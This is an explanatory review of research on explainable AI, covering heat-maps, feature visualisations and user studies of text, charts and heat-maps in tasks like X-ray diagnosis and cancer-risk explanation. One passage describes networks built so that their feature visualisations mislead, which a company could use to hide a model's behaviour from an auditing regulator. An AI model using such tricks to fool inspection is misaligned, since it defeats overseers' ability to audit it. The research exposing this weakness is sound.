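*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of closely related inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose age and years as a customer nearly always rise together. One model may rely on age and an equally accurate one on years as a customer. A ranking that stays the same for both models (stable) must be wrong about one of them (unfaithful), unless it leaves the two inputs unranked (incomplete). A bank that retrains its model may therefore find a different input ranked first, even though the predictions are just as good.

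### Pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation, a different technique, tries to show what a unit responds to in general. A program starts with random noise and keeps adjusting it to raise the unit's activation. For a unit that detects feathers, the result may be a strange picture full of feather-like patterns.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations were misleading. They added a small circuit that could tell real photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.5% accuracy. With this circuit, a unit responded to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts in synthetic pictures, so its visualisation showed a doughnut. They could also make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Altering every visualisation in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on real photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

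This manipulation requires access to the network, and Geirhos and colleagues think it may rarely be plausible in practice. It matters most for audits, where a company could hide what its model does from a regulator who relies on such pictures.

They therefore also tested an unaltered network. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. But in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of other things did. The activations were more similar in the later layers, but that does not prove that the network had processed the two kinds of picture in the same way up to that point.

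There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about feature visualisations. They show roughly where a unit's activation is highest, but a function's highest point reveals little about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, seeing the picture does not guarantee that someone can correctly predict even whether a new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. They recommend using these pictures to form ideas about a network but not to confirm them, and always looking at real images that activate the unit as well.

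## What people learn from heat-maps

A heat-map can pass technical checks without helping anyone understand the network. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people a task, such as predicting the network's next answer, and comparing how well people do with and without heat-maps.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how well people did on such tasks, leaving out studies that only asked for opinions. Of the 68, 47 compared heat-maps with no explanation:

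| Result | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Some null effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Some benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| Some cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can have several results. For example, maps might make people more accurate but slower. The table also doesn't show the size of the effects, so a benefit in a single condition counts as much as a benefit in every condition. Müller set no minimum quality standard for the studies, and only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis.

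### Why the task matters

Müller's main finding is that the value of a heat-map depends more on what people have to do with it than on the method that produced it:

| Task | Typical result with heat-maps |
|---|---|
| Detect a bias or fault in the AI | The most consistent benefits |
| Learn how the AI correctly tells similar things apart | Benefits, in two studies |
| Work out why the AI confuses similar things | No benefit |
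| Classify everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classify difficult pictures, such as medical scans | Usually no benefit |
| Learn to classify, with maps as feedback during training | Benefits, in two studies |

Heat-maps tended to help when people mainly needed to know where to look. If the nature reserve's network identifies foxes by the fence behind them, a red patch over the fence shows the problem. But if the network confuses foxes with dogs, the patch may cover the head of either animal, and the rangers still won't know what about the head caused the mistake.

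Heat-maps helped people with tasks about the AI mostly when its answer was wrong, because the maps could show that it had used the wrong part of the picture. They helped with tasks about the picture itself only when the AI's answer was correct.

The explanation method made a difference in 52.9% of the studies, more than any other factor. But Müller warns that this figure exaggerates the method's importance, because most studies compared methods and few compared tasks. Even distorting the maps badly often made little difference. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. They already knew where to find the wrinkles, and the hard part was judging age from them.

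The method matters more when people can see only the parts of a picture that the map selects. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues asked people to classify pictures from such fragments. Grad-CAM's fragments worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects. The pattern was reversed for XRAI, another method that selects connected regions.

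A newer review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution methods, including heat-maps, often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effects on decisions and over-reliance were less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or named medical concepts improved both opinions and objective results. The reviewers describe the evidence as methodologically fragile, and they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

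### Predicting the network's answer

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested how well 64 people with a technical background could predict whether a network would detect a cat or horse in a new photograph. Before each of 14 predictions, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw heat-maps of those 12. The new photographs had no heat-maps.

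When predicting whether the network would report the animal in a photograph, people who had seen heat-maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who had not. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the maps did not make people more confident. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, including four where there was none, so someone who predicted "yes" every time would have scored 71%.

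Participants in all groups overestimated how often the network would be right. They predicted that it would be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9% of the photographs the researchers had chosen. Participants correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct answers, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Heat-maps were least informative for the misses, because when the network had found little evidence of a cat or horse, the map was nearly blank and did not show what was missing.

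Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, provide a more direct test of whether the task matters, because they used the same procedure for three different problems:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The network told apart two plant families that non-experts could not easily distinguish by leaf shape.
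- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The analysis included about 240 people for each problem. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and they did this three times. Some saw heat-maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the network.

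The table shows each group's accuracy relative to people who saw no maps, so 1 means no difference. An asterisk marks a statistically significant benefit.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
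| Striking areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's answers in the last test on huskies and wolves, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. But Grad-CAM didn't significantly improve predictions for leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

Of the reasons Colin and colleagues considered for the failure with foxes, a plausible one is that the highlighted areas looked much more alike for the two kinds of fox than for the huskies and wolves or the leaves. A map can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their length, shape or colour mattered. The fox maps were not noticeably more complex than the others, and they did not seem less faithful, at least according to the deletion test. Across the problems where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. With only three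 problems, though, other differences between them could also explain the failure.

### Naming what the network used

Asking people to predict a network's answer tests a heat-map indirectly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead asked people what the network had relied on. The researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption written on each one. In some training sets the caption always named the right object, and in others it was often or always a random word. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that still did well must have been using the picture.

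Fifty people looked at sets of four pictures with heat-maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

For one network, people thought the caption mattered more for recognising taxis, when the picture did. Some heat-map methods tend to colour sharp edges, such as those of letters, whether or not the network relies on them, and this may have contributed to the mistake. The experiment cannot show whether the map was misleading or people misread a good one. It used only two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other did not. A reader who saw only one map could not have known whether to trust it.

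### Finding a bias

In the experiment with captions, people had to judge which of two things mattered more. It is easier to notice that a network is using something it should not use at all. In an early experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people trusted a network less after heat-maps showed that it recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In interviews that Müller reviews, AI developers described using heat-maps to form and test ideas about what a network had learned. But some stopped looking once they had found one apparent problem, often from a few pictures.

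Snow behind a wolf is easy to see, and most people would recognise it as a bad reason to call the animal a wolf. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when people do not know what to look for. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. If she makes heat-maps only for X-rays without the tag, they cannot highlight it.

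The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. Some networks were sound, and others relied on a cue that the researchers had planted, such as a tag. They warned some participants about possible cues but not others. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Network and explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
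| Sound, no explanation | 4 | 3 |
| Sound, heat-maps | 4 | 4 |
| Biased, no explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Biased, heat-maps | 3 | 3 |

People who received no warning rated the biased network one point lower when they saw heat-maps. The maps may have raised some doubts, but the lower rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale. Among people who saw heat-maps, a warning changed neither median rating. Heat-maps can also raise false alarms. In the researchers' technical tests, they often highlighted a tag even when the network ignored it.

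Of the explanations, only a concept test developed by Kim and colleagues led people to reject the biased network, with a median rating of 2. The test uses sample pictures of a concept, such as stripes, which someone has to collect, and measures how sensitive the network's answer is to that concept. It worked only for people who had received the warning. Someone also has to think of the right concept to test, so the method is no better suited to finding a cue that nobody suspects.

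*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for how much the explanations of sound networks differ from those of biased ones. Such a score can show that the explanations contain information about the bias, but not whether people notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend heat-maps for confirming a specific suspicion about a visible cue. The engineer should use X-rays that contain the tag and make maps for the diagnosis it might indicate. She should also add the tag to other X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes. This second check is essential for a cue such as a blurred background, which the maps did not reliably show even when the researchers knew about it.

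### Making decisions

Most people who see a heat-map at work have to make a decision, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or a product has a defect, rather than inspect the network. They see the map alongside the AI's advice.

Two sets of experiments with professionals seem to have opposite results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) compared AI advice with and without heat-maps. Factory workers made 9,600 assessments of whether electronic products had defects, and radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays for lung lesions. Both groups did better with heat-maps, and the factory workers' median error rate was five times lower.

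Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of biased AI in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians got the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 got them without.

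Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a standard AI with image-based explanations. This gain includes the benefit of the AI's advice, so it does not measure the effect of the explanations alone. A systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the harm.

The two results are compatible. A worker can look at the highlighted part of a circuit board and see whether it is defective, so the map makes the advice easier to check. Müller cites Fok and Weld's proposal that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the advice. A diagnosis of heart failure is harder to verify from a coloured patch, because the doctor must also judge whether the patch is a good reason for the diagnosis.

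The result also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose heat-maps raise people's accuracy from 90% to 95% when the AI is right but lower it from 60% to 40% when the AI is wrong:

| AI is right | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| 80% of the time | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 70% of the time | 81.0% | 78.5% |

The same heat-map would help in one workplace and do harm in another. If an experiment reports only average accuracy, readers can therefore miss serious over-reliance on the AI, especially if the AI rarely errs during the test.

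Müller describes a medical study in which heat-maps made doctors' diagnoses more accurate when the patient had the disease, but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. In another study, people shown heat-maps agreed with the AI more often when it was uncertain and less often when it was confident, which is the opposite of what a good explanation should achieve.

### Common misreadings

Some of these failures come from treating the location of the evidence as the reason for the answer. A patch over a fox's ears shows where the network found evidence, and readers supply the reason themselves, perhaps by assuming that the network detected pointed ears. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that a map also depends on the question it is meant to answer. For example, the evidence that a car is a sports car may differ from the evidence that it is a sports car rather than another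 type. Readers who don't know which comparison the map makes can easily misinterpret it.

In research that Müller reviews, people also tended to infer that the AI was right when the heat-map highlighted informative areas. In one study, maps that highlighted such areas led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. A network that mistakes a dog for a fox may well be relying on the animal's head, so a map that highlights the head is not evidence that the answer is right.

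People make a similar mistake when they compare several pictures. They tend to assume that the features highlighted in correctly classified pictures are relevant and those highlighted in misclassified ones are not, although a network may use the same feature in both.

A third mistake is to assume that areas without colour did not matter. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people what the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features named by those with heat-maps were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% for those without. People without maps more often named general properties such as the background or colour. Contrast, lighting and colour tint have no single location in a photograph for a map to mark.

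This result does not prove that the maps made people dismiss those properties, because the figures are shares of all the features people named. Naming more legs and ears lowers the share for everything else. The researchers had also asked which features the network ignored, but many participants misunderstood the question. A study of chess players in Müller's review gives better evidence that people overlook unmarked areas. When the maps failed to highlight an important feature of the position, players tended to miss it.

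Adding information about what the network detected may prevent some of these mistakes. For example, a display could show the highlighted ears beside other pictures in which the network responded to similar features. In every study in Müller's review that combined heat-maps with this kind of information, people did better than with standard maps alone. But researchers often designed these studies to demonstrate their own new method, so the advantage may be smaller in a neutral comparison.

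### Highlighted words

A heat-map of a text colours words instead of pixels, so readers do not have to guess what object a coloured patch covers. But they still cannot see how the model used a highlighted word. If "bad" is highlighted in "not bad at all", readers cannot tell whether the model took the "not" into account.

Alqaraawi and colleagues summarise several experiments with highlighted words, including one by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify fake reviews. Explanations without the AI's prediction improved people's accuracy slightly, while showing them the prediction helped much more. Highlighting also made people trust the AI's predictions more, even when the highlighted words were random.

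In another experiment, by Springer and Whittaker, a system estimated the emotional tone of what people had written. The highlighting made users realise that the system scored individual words without considering the context, and this disappointed them. They had learned something true about the system, so a drop in satisfaction does not necessarily mean that an explanation has failed.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) studied an AI that answered questions about a passage of text. They recruited 136 people, and half of the AI's answers were wrong by design. As explanations, some participants saw words highlighted by other people, and others saw words highlighted by integrated gradients or another attribution method. Participants found the human highlighting more helpful, but it did not significantly improve their performance.

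People who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations generally did better. Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw it had the highest average score. The differences between groups were not significant, and distrust is a good strategy when half the AI's answers are wrong. With a more accurate AI, the same distrust could lead people to rely on it too little. Still, the results show how an explanation that looks helpful can do harm when it supports a wrong answer.

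How a display presents the words can also change how well people think they understand. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) compared word heat-maps with bar charts that carried the same information. People found the system more predictable with heat-maps. When the researchers added errors to the system's estimates of whether words were positive or negative, people made worse predictions but found the system just as predictable as before.

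*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) collected ratings, which measure people's opinions rather than their understanding. It found that ratings of highlighted words in medical articles depended on the design and the type of article. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds averaged 2.58 for helpfulness, compared with 1.75 for bars. Ratings of the model's predicted probability stayed much the same across designs.

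### Synthetic pictures or real examples?

People may also not need feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures of what a unit detects, because a few photographs that strongly activate the unit could show them the same thing.

Borowski and colleagues compared synthetic pictures with photographs as explanations in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw one kind or the other as examples of what a unit in the network responded to, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs, where guessing would have given 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. When they saw only one example, they were right 65% of the time with synthetic pictures and 73% with photographs.

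Synthetic pictures convey useful information, but ordinary photographs convey more and are easier to produce. Photographs probably convey more partly because the test also used photographs, so people could look for a direct resemblance. This advantage is fair if the aim is to predict how a unit will respond to real images. However, the task tests only whether people can predict a single unit's response, not the network's answer.

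## Text, picture or both: the direct comparisons

When researchers ask people which explanation they prefer, text usually does well, either alone or beside a picture. Experiments that measure decisions or comprehension have more mixed results, and no form is best for every task. The form people like most can also lead them to accept wrong advice.

### Text and heat-maps in X-ray diagnosis

Kayser and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, with 85 doctors and medical students who had all been trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers chose this group because diagnostic aids tend to be most useful to people with medical training who are not experts in the task.

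Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with some information about the patient and one finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Participants judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: advice with no explanation, with a heat-map, with text, and with both. They believed each condition used a different AI, but the same network gave all the advice. Across the study, each X-ray appeared equally often in every condition.

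Grad-CAM produced the heat-maps, and a language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports produced the text. The language model received the suggested finding as well as information from the X-ray, so it gave reasons for the finding even when it was wrong.

Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But text had opposite effects in different cases, as this table of differences in accuracy shows:

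| Cases | Text compared with heat-map | Text compared with both |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | 6.2 points worse | 7.3 points worse |
| Advice right, but explanation relatively inaccurate | 6.6 points better | 5.7 points better |

The results in both rows probably arose because text made people more willing to agree with the AI. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time when the explanation was text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation. Agreeing more often helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong.

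Text was especially risky when the advice was wrong but the explanation contained a lot of accurate information. People were then 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis can count as accurate because radiologists scored it on whether it pointed to relevant signs. For example, a text might correctly describe a cloudy patch that could be bleeding in the lung but has another cause.

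### When the explanation matches the advice

Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, which gives four situations:

| | Less accurate explanation | More accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Helps people notice the error | Misleads people into agreeing |
| Advice right | Makes people doubt good advice | Convinces people of good advice |

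The combination of text and heat-map did best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice (the top-left and bottom-right cells). In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy was 76.5% with text alone and about 84% with both. The combination was also 6.3 points better than no explanation and 4.5 points better than a heat-map alone.

One possible reason is that people can compare the text with the heat-map. If the text describes fluid at the bottom of the left lung and the heat-map colours the top of the right lung, at least one of them must be wrong. A strange heat-map may also be a warning in itself. When people correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated inaccurate heat-maps as more useful than accurate ones, but there was no such pattern for text.

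When the explanation did not match the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat-maps and by 3.9 points with the combination, although the second drop was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). A doctor cannot know in advance whether the explanation matches the advice, so a hospital cannot get only the benefit. To get mostly the benefit, it would need a system whose explanations usually get worse when its advice is wrong.

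The researchers also partly chose the balance of good and bad cases, since they selected the 80 X-rays from 160 so that accurate and inaccurate explanations would both be well represented. A hospital with a different mixture might see an overall benefit or loss from the combination.

Making many comparisons will produce a few apparent effects by chance, so Kayser and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction for multiple tests. The combination's benefit in matching cases remained significant, but some other effects did not. Before the correction, the combination's advantages over text and over no explanation had p-values below .005. They reported the harm from text with wrong advice only as p < .05, so that result is more likely to be due to chance.

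The answers treated as correct are also uncertain. They came from a majority vote of three radiologists who agreed only moderately with one another, even after the researchers had removed the most disputed X-rays.

At the end, participants ranked the four versions:

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% | 42.8 |
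| Text and heat-map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% | 43.1 |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% | 36.0 |
| Heat-map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% | 39.6 |

Text had the best average rank, even though it did worst when the advice was wrong. People also estimated that the AI with heat-maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose a version by asking its doctors might well have picked text alone.

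### Text and charts

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared text with bar charts as explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Nearly 100 members of the public and 69 medical students read about fictitious patients, such as a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had indigestion, difficulty swallowing and little appetite. QCancer estimated her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%.

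Each participant saw two of three explanations: a chart of SHAP values, a chart of occlusion values, and a list of sentences giving the occlusion values. An occlusion value is how far the risk falls when one fact is changed to a healthy value. For example, this patient's risk would fall by 30.8 points, to about 1%, without the difficulty swallowing.

The study had no text version of SHAP because the researchers could not find a simple sentence that described its values fairly. A sentence such as "this symptom raised your risk by 10 points" would leave out the averaging behind the number. The choice of attribution method can therefore limit the forms an explanation can take.

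Occlusion values can be misread as shares of the total risk, whether they appear in a chart or in a sentence. For this patient, the five facts that raised the risk had values of 30.8, 28.7, 22.1, 17.7 and 11.3 points. They add up to more than 110 points, although her whole risk was 31.9%. The sum exceeds her risk because the facts strengthen one another, so changing any one of them removes much of the same risk.

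Many people probably misunderstood the explanations. Rago and colleagues tested comprehension by asking which of four definitions described the percentages in the explanation. Only medical students with occlusion explanations did reliably better than guessing, and they were right only about 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The analysis combined the occlusion charts with the occlusion text, so we can't tell from it which worked better.

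A simpler question in the same study does allow that comparison. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers asked them to name the most important factor in each explanation:

| Readers and patients | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, high-risk patients | 80.8% | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Public, low-risk patients | 45.5% | 57.4% | 90.3% |
| Students, high-risk patients | 92.8% | 84.4% | 94.6% |
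| Students, low-risk patients | 69.6% | 87.5% | 89.2% |

For low-risk patients, the public did much better with text than with charts. The researchers had drawn all the low-risk charts to the same scale, which probably made the bars hard to tell apart, especially in the SHAP charts. A chart with longer bars might therefore have worked as well as the text. For high-risk patients, the public found the main factor almost as often in the occlusion chart as in the text.

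People also rated how well they understood each explanation, on a scale from 0 to 10. The public gave the text an average of 6.57 and the occlusion chart 5.62, although both showed the same values. The students gave them 6.73 and 6.81. Both groups rated the text higher than the SHAP chart. These ratings are fairly high, given that most people could not say what the percentages meant.

### When the best form depends on the explanation

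Delaunay tested text and charts with three kinds of explanation: attributions, rules and counterfactuals. The 280 participants estimated a person's risk of obesity or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They then saw an AI's prediction, usually with an explanation, and ticked the facts they thought the AI had used.

The text versions were bulleted lists. The charts were more unusual, especially those for rules. One rule predicted obesity for someone who had a family history of it, was between 23 and 26, and did no physical activity. Its chart showed the confidence of the prediction rising from 50% with the family history alone to 71% with age added and 90% with all three.

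Delaunay scored the answers on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the ticked facts that the explanation had named, and recall is the share of the named facts that the person ticked. If an explanation names three facts and someone ticks four, including two of those three, their precision is 2/4, or 50%, and their recall is 2/3, or 67%.

Precision varied greatly with the kind of explanation, but did not differ significantly overall between text and charts. In the obesity task, median precision was about 0.9 with rules and above 0.5 with attributions. With counterfactuals it was about 0.3, no better than with no explanation.

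In the same task, people found more of the named facts in text when the explanation was a rule or a set of attributions, but more in a chart when it was a counterfactual. This pattern did not appear in the task about reoffending.

Among people who had first disagreed with the AI about obesity, those who saw charts also became more confident in their final predictions. Again, the effect did not appear in the reoffending task. Each version had only 20 participants and the analysis included dozens of statistical tests, so the effects that appeared in only one task may be due to chance.

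The precision scores also put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. A counterfactual includes only the facts that would have to change, so a person who ticks another fact that the AI used gets a lower score. The test measures how well people pick out the facts in an explanation, not how well they predict what the AI will do.

Delaunay found no correlation between how well people said they understood the AI and how well they did on the test. Some people who had received no explanation did not seem to notice it was missing when asked about its strengths and weaknesses.

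Rago and colleagues report that Schmude and colleagues compared text, dialogue and interactive explanations, and that people understood text least well and liked it least. People can therefore prefer text to a chart but still like it less than an explanation that lets them ask questions.

The order of information can also affect comprehension. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested different orders in explanations of recommendations. People answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order was based on their own past behaviour, compared with 63.9% to 73.0% for three other ways of choosing the order. A comparison of text and charts could therefore mislead if one version happens to put the most relevant fact first.

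### Adding text to a picture

Designers can often use both text and pictures by adding a paragraph to a chart or heat-map they already have. Truss and colleagues tested this with 128 people and seven displays, including a SHAP chart, a heat-map of a circuit board and highlighted words in a short biography. Everyone rated each display once without text and once with text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

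With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53, and least for the highlighted biography, by 0.19. The biography already had the highest ratings, perhaps because highlighted words need less explaining.

The text added information to the pictures. The researchers gave the language model details about each AI, such as its task, data and performance. The circuit-board text explained that the AI rejects boards with a quality score below 90 and that yellow areas had influenced its assessment. Readers without the text had to work out what the colours meant.

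It also told them that heat-maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That sentence could increase trust even if the reader learned nothing about how the AI had assessed this board. Truss and colleagues found that nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically linked to the increase in perceived understanding. But participants rated both their trust and their understanding themselves, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on everything.

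Participants were not asked to answer questions about the models or judge whether a prediction was right. The results are good evidence that text makes unfamiliar displays feel easier to understand. They cannot rule out the problem in the X-ray study, where people liked text but also accepted more wrong advice when they had it. High ratings also do not show that such text is accurate, as Feldhus and colleagues found with GPT-3.5's descriptions in *Saliency Map Verbalization*.

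In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023) built an app that suggests exercises and lessons to people with chronic pain, and 262 people used it to record recent episodes. The app first explained its suggestions in text to 143 of them and with a picture to the other 119. The picture listed the themes in their answers and highlighted the ones behind the suggestion. Everyone then used a version with both text and picture.

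Most people preferred having both, but the preference was stronger when the addition was text:

| What people saw first | What the researchers added | Preferred the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Text | 83.7% |
| Text | Picture | 73.7% |

People's comments suggest a reason. The picture gave a quick overview, but some people saw it only as a summary of what they had typed, not as an explanation. The text could include reasons, for example that negative emotions increase the perception of pain and that mindfulness can reduce those emotions. The picture left this out, so people who wanted the text may have wanted it for the extra information.

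People's ratings favoured the combination less than their preferences did. After correcting for multiple tests, the researchers found no difference in trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. They report that people found the combination more useful, but other figures in the paper make this hard to interpret. On a 100-point scale, people who enjoy demanding thinking rated the combination 3.9 points less useful than the single form, while people who enjoy it less rated it only 1.6 points more useful.

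Participants also always saw the combination second, when they already knew how the app worked. The study did not test whether they understood the suggestions any better with it.

### How much depends on the reader

Experience with charts may explain part of the disagreement. In the study of cancer risk, members of the public thought they understood text better than a chart with the same values, while medical students rated the two about equally. The students also found the main factor more reliably in the charts for low-risk patients. Truss and colleagues found that, by people's own ratings, adding text most helped those who rarely used tools for explaining AI. In research on lessons, beginners also benefit more than experts from extra guidance.

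Knowing about AI does not always make people more careful. Truss and colleagues cite a study in which people with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. In their own experiment, adding text increased trust more among people who used AI more often in everyday life.

The effect of visual explanations may also depend on the reader's expertise. Kayser and colleagues cite research by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who were not specialists in the task, and a study by Tang and colleagues in which maps of suspected lung nodules did not improve performance. A specialist may find a nodule without help, in which case a map adds little. The 85 participants in the X-ray study were not specialists, so its results may not apply to experienced radiologists.

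People's preferences may also depend on the stakes. A 2021 study by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert compared text, pictures and a combination of the two in a low-stakes setting. According to Rago and colleagues, people without expertise preferred the visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than text. Szymanski and colleagues think the users of the pain app cared more about text because people need information more than they need an attractive display when their health is involved.

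Even so, a designer cannot simply give each reader the form they prefer. In the 2021 study, people would have received the pictures they misread, and in the X-ray study many doctors would have received text alone.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the text and pictures differed in content as well as form. The X-ray text could describe the location, size and severity of a finding and how certain it was, while the heat-map could show only location. The pain app's text gave a medical reason that the picture lacked. Truss and colleagues' text added instructions and background. These studies can help someone choose between packages of information that a real product might offer, but they are weak evidence that words themselves are better than pictures.

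The comparison of occlusion text with occlusion charts comes closest to changing only the form of the explanation. Text had a clear advantage for the public when the patients were low-risk, and little or none for students. This fits the idea that text helps when a chart is hard to read, and helps less when the chart is clearer or the reader is better at reading charts.

The best form of explanation depends on the task, because each form makes some questions easier to answer. A heat-map suits tasks like inspecting circuit boards, where people can check the marked part themselves. For an X-ray, a sentence can name the finding that a heat-map only locates, but it can also make a wrong diagnosis sound reasonable.

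Even within a single experiment, the choice of measure can reverse the result. In the X-ray study, text came first in the average rankings, made no significant difference to overall accuracy, and did worst when the AI was wrong.

The AI's accuracy also affects the result, as it does with heat-maps. In the X-ray study, 30% of the advice was wrong, so there were many cases in which text could do harm. Text might have looked better with a more accurate AI.

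### Choosing a form

The table below suggests a starting point for common questions, based on these comparisons and on the experiments that tested a single form. "Moderate" means that at least one experiment measured how well people did on a similar task. "Weak" means that the evidence is indirect, conflicting or based only on ratings. No row has strong evidence, which would require several independent experiments with the same content in different forms. The suggestions assume that the explanation is faithful to the model, because presenting a false explanation more clearly will mislead people more.

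| Reader and question | Form to try first | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant: what would have changed the decision? | A counterfactual sentence about something the applicant can change | Weak. Counterfactuals improved decisions in Cau and Spano's loan study, but its participants were assessing applications, not making them. |
| Member of the public: which facts raised this score most? | A short list of sentences in order of importance, with a chart if there is room | Moderate for finding the main factor, from Rago and colleagues. Weak for understanding what the numbers mean. |
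| Person new to AI explanations: how do I read this display? | The display with a short text on how to read it | Weak. Truss and colleagues found higher perceived understanding but did not test comprehension. |
| Doctor who is not a specialist: is this diagnosis right? | Text and a heat-map together, in preference to text alone | Moderate. Kayser and colleagues found a benefit when explanation and advice matched, but none across all cases. |
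| Factory inspector: is this part defective? | A heat-map over a photograph of the part | Moderate. Factory workers made far fewer errors with heat-maps than with advice alone. |
| Developer: is the model using something it shouldn't? | A heat-map, followed by a test that changes the suspected cue | Moderate for visible cues that the developer already suspects. Weak for unexpected ones. |
| Person with a new case: what will this small set of rules decide? | A decision table or a shallow tree | Moderate. Experiments disagree about which of the two is better. |
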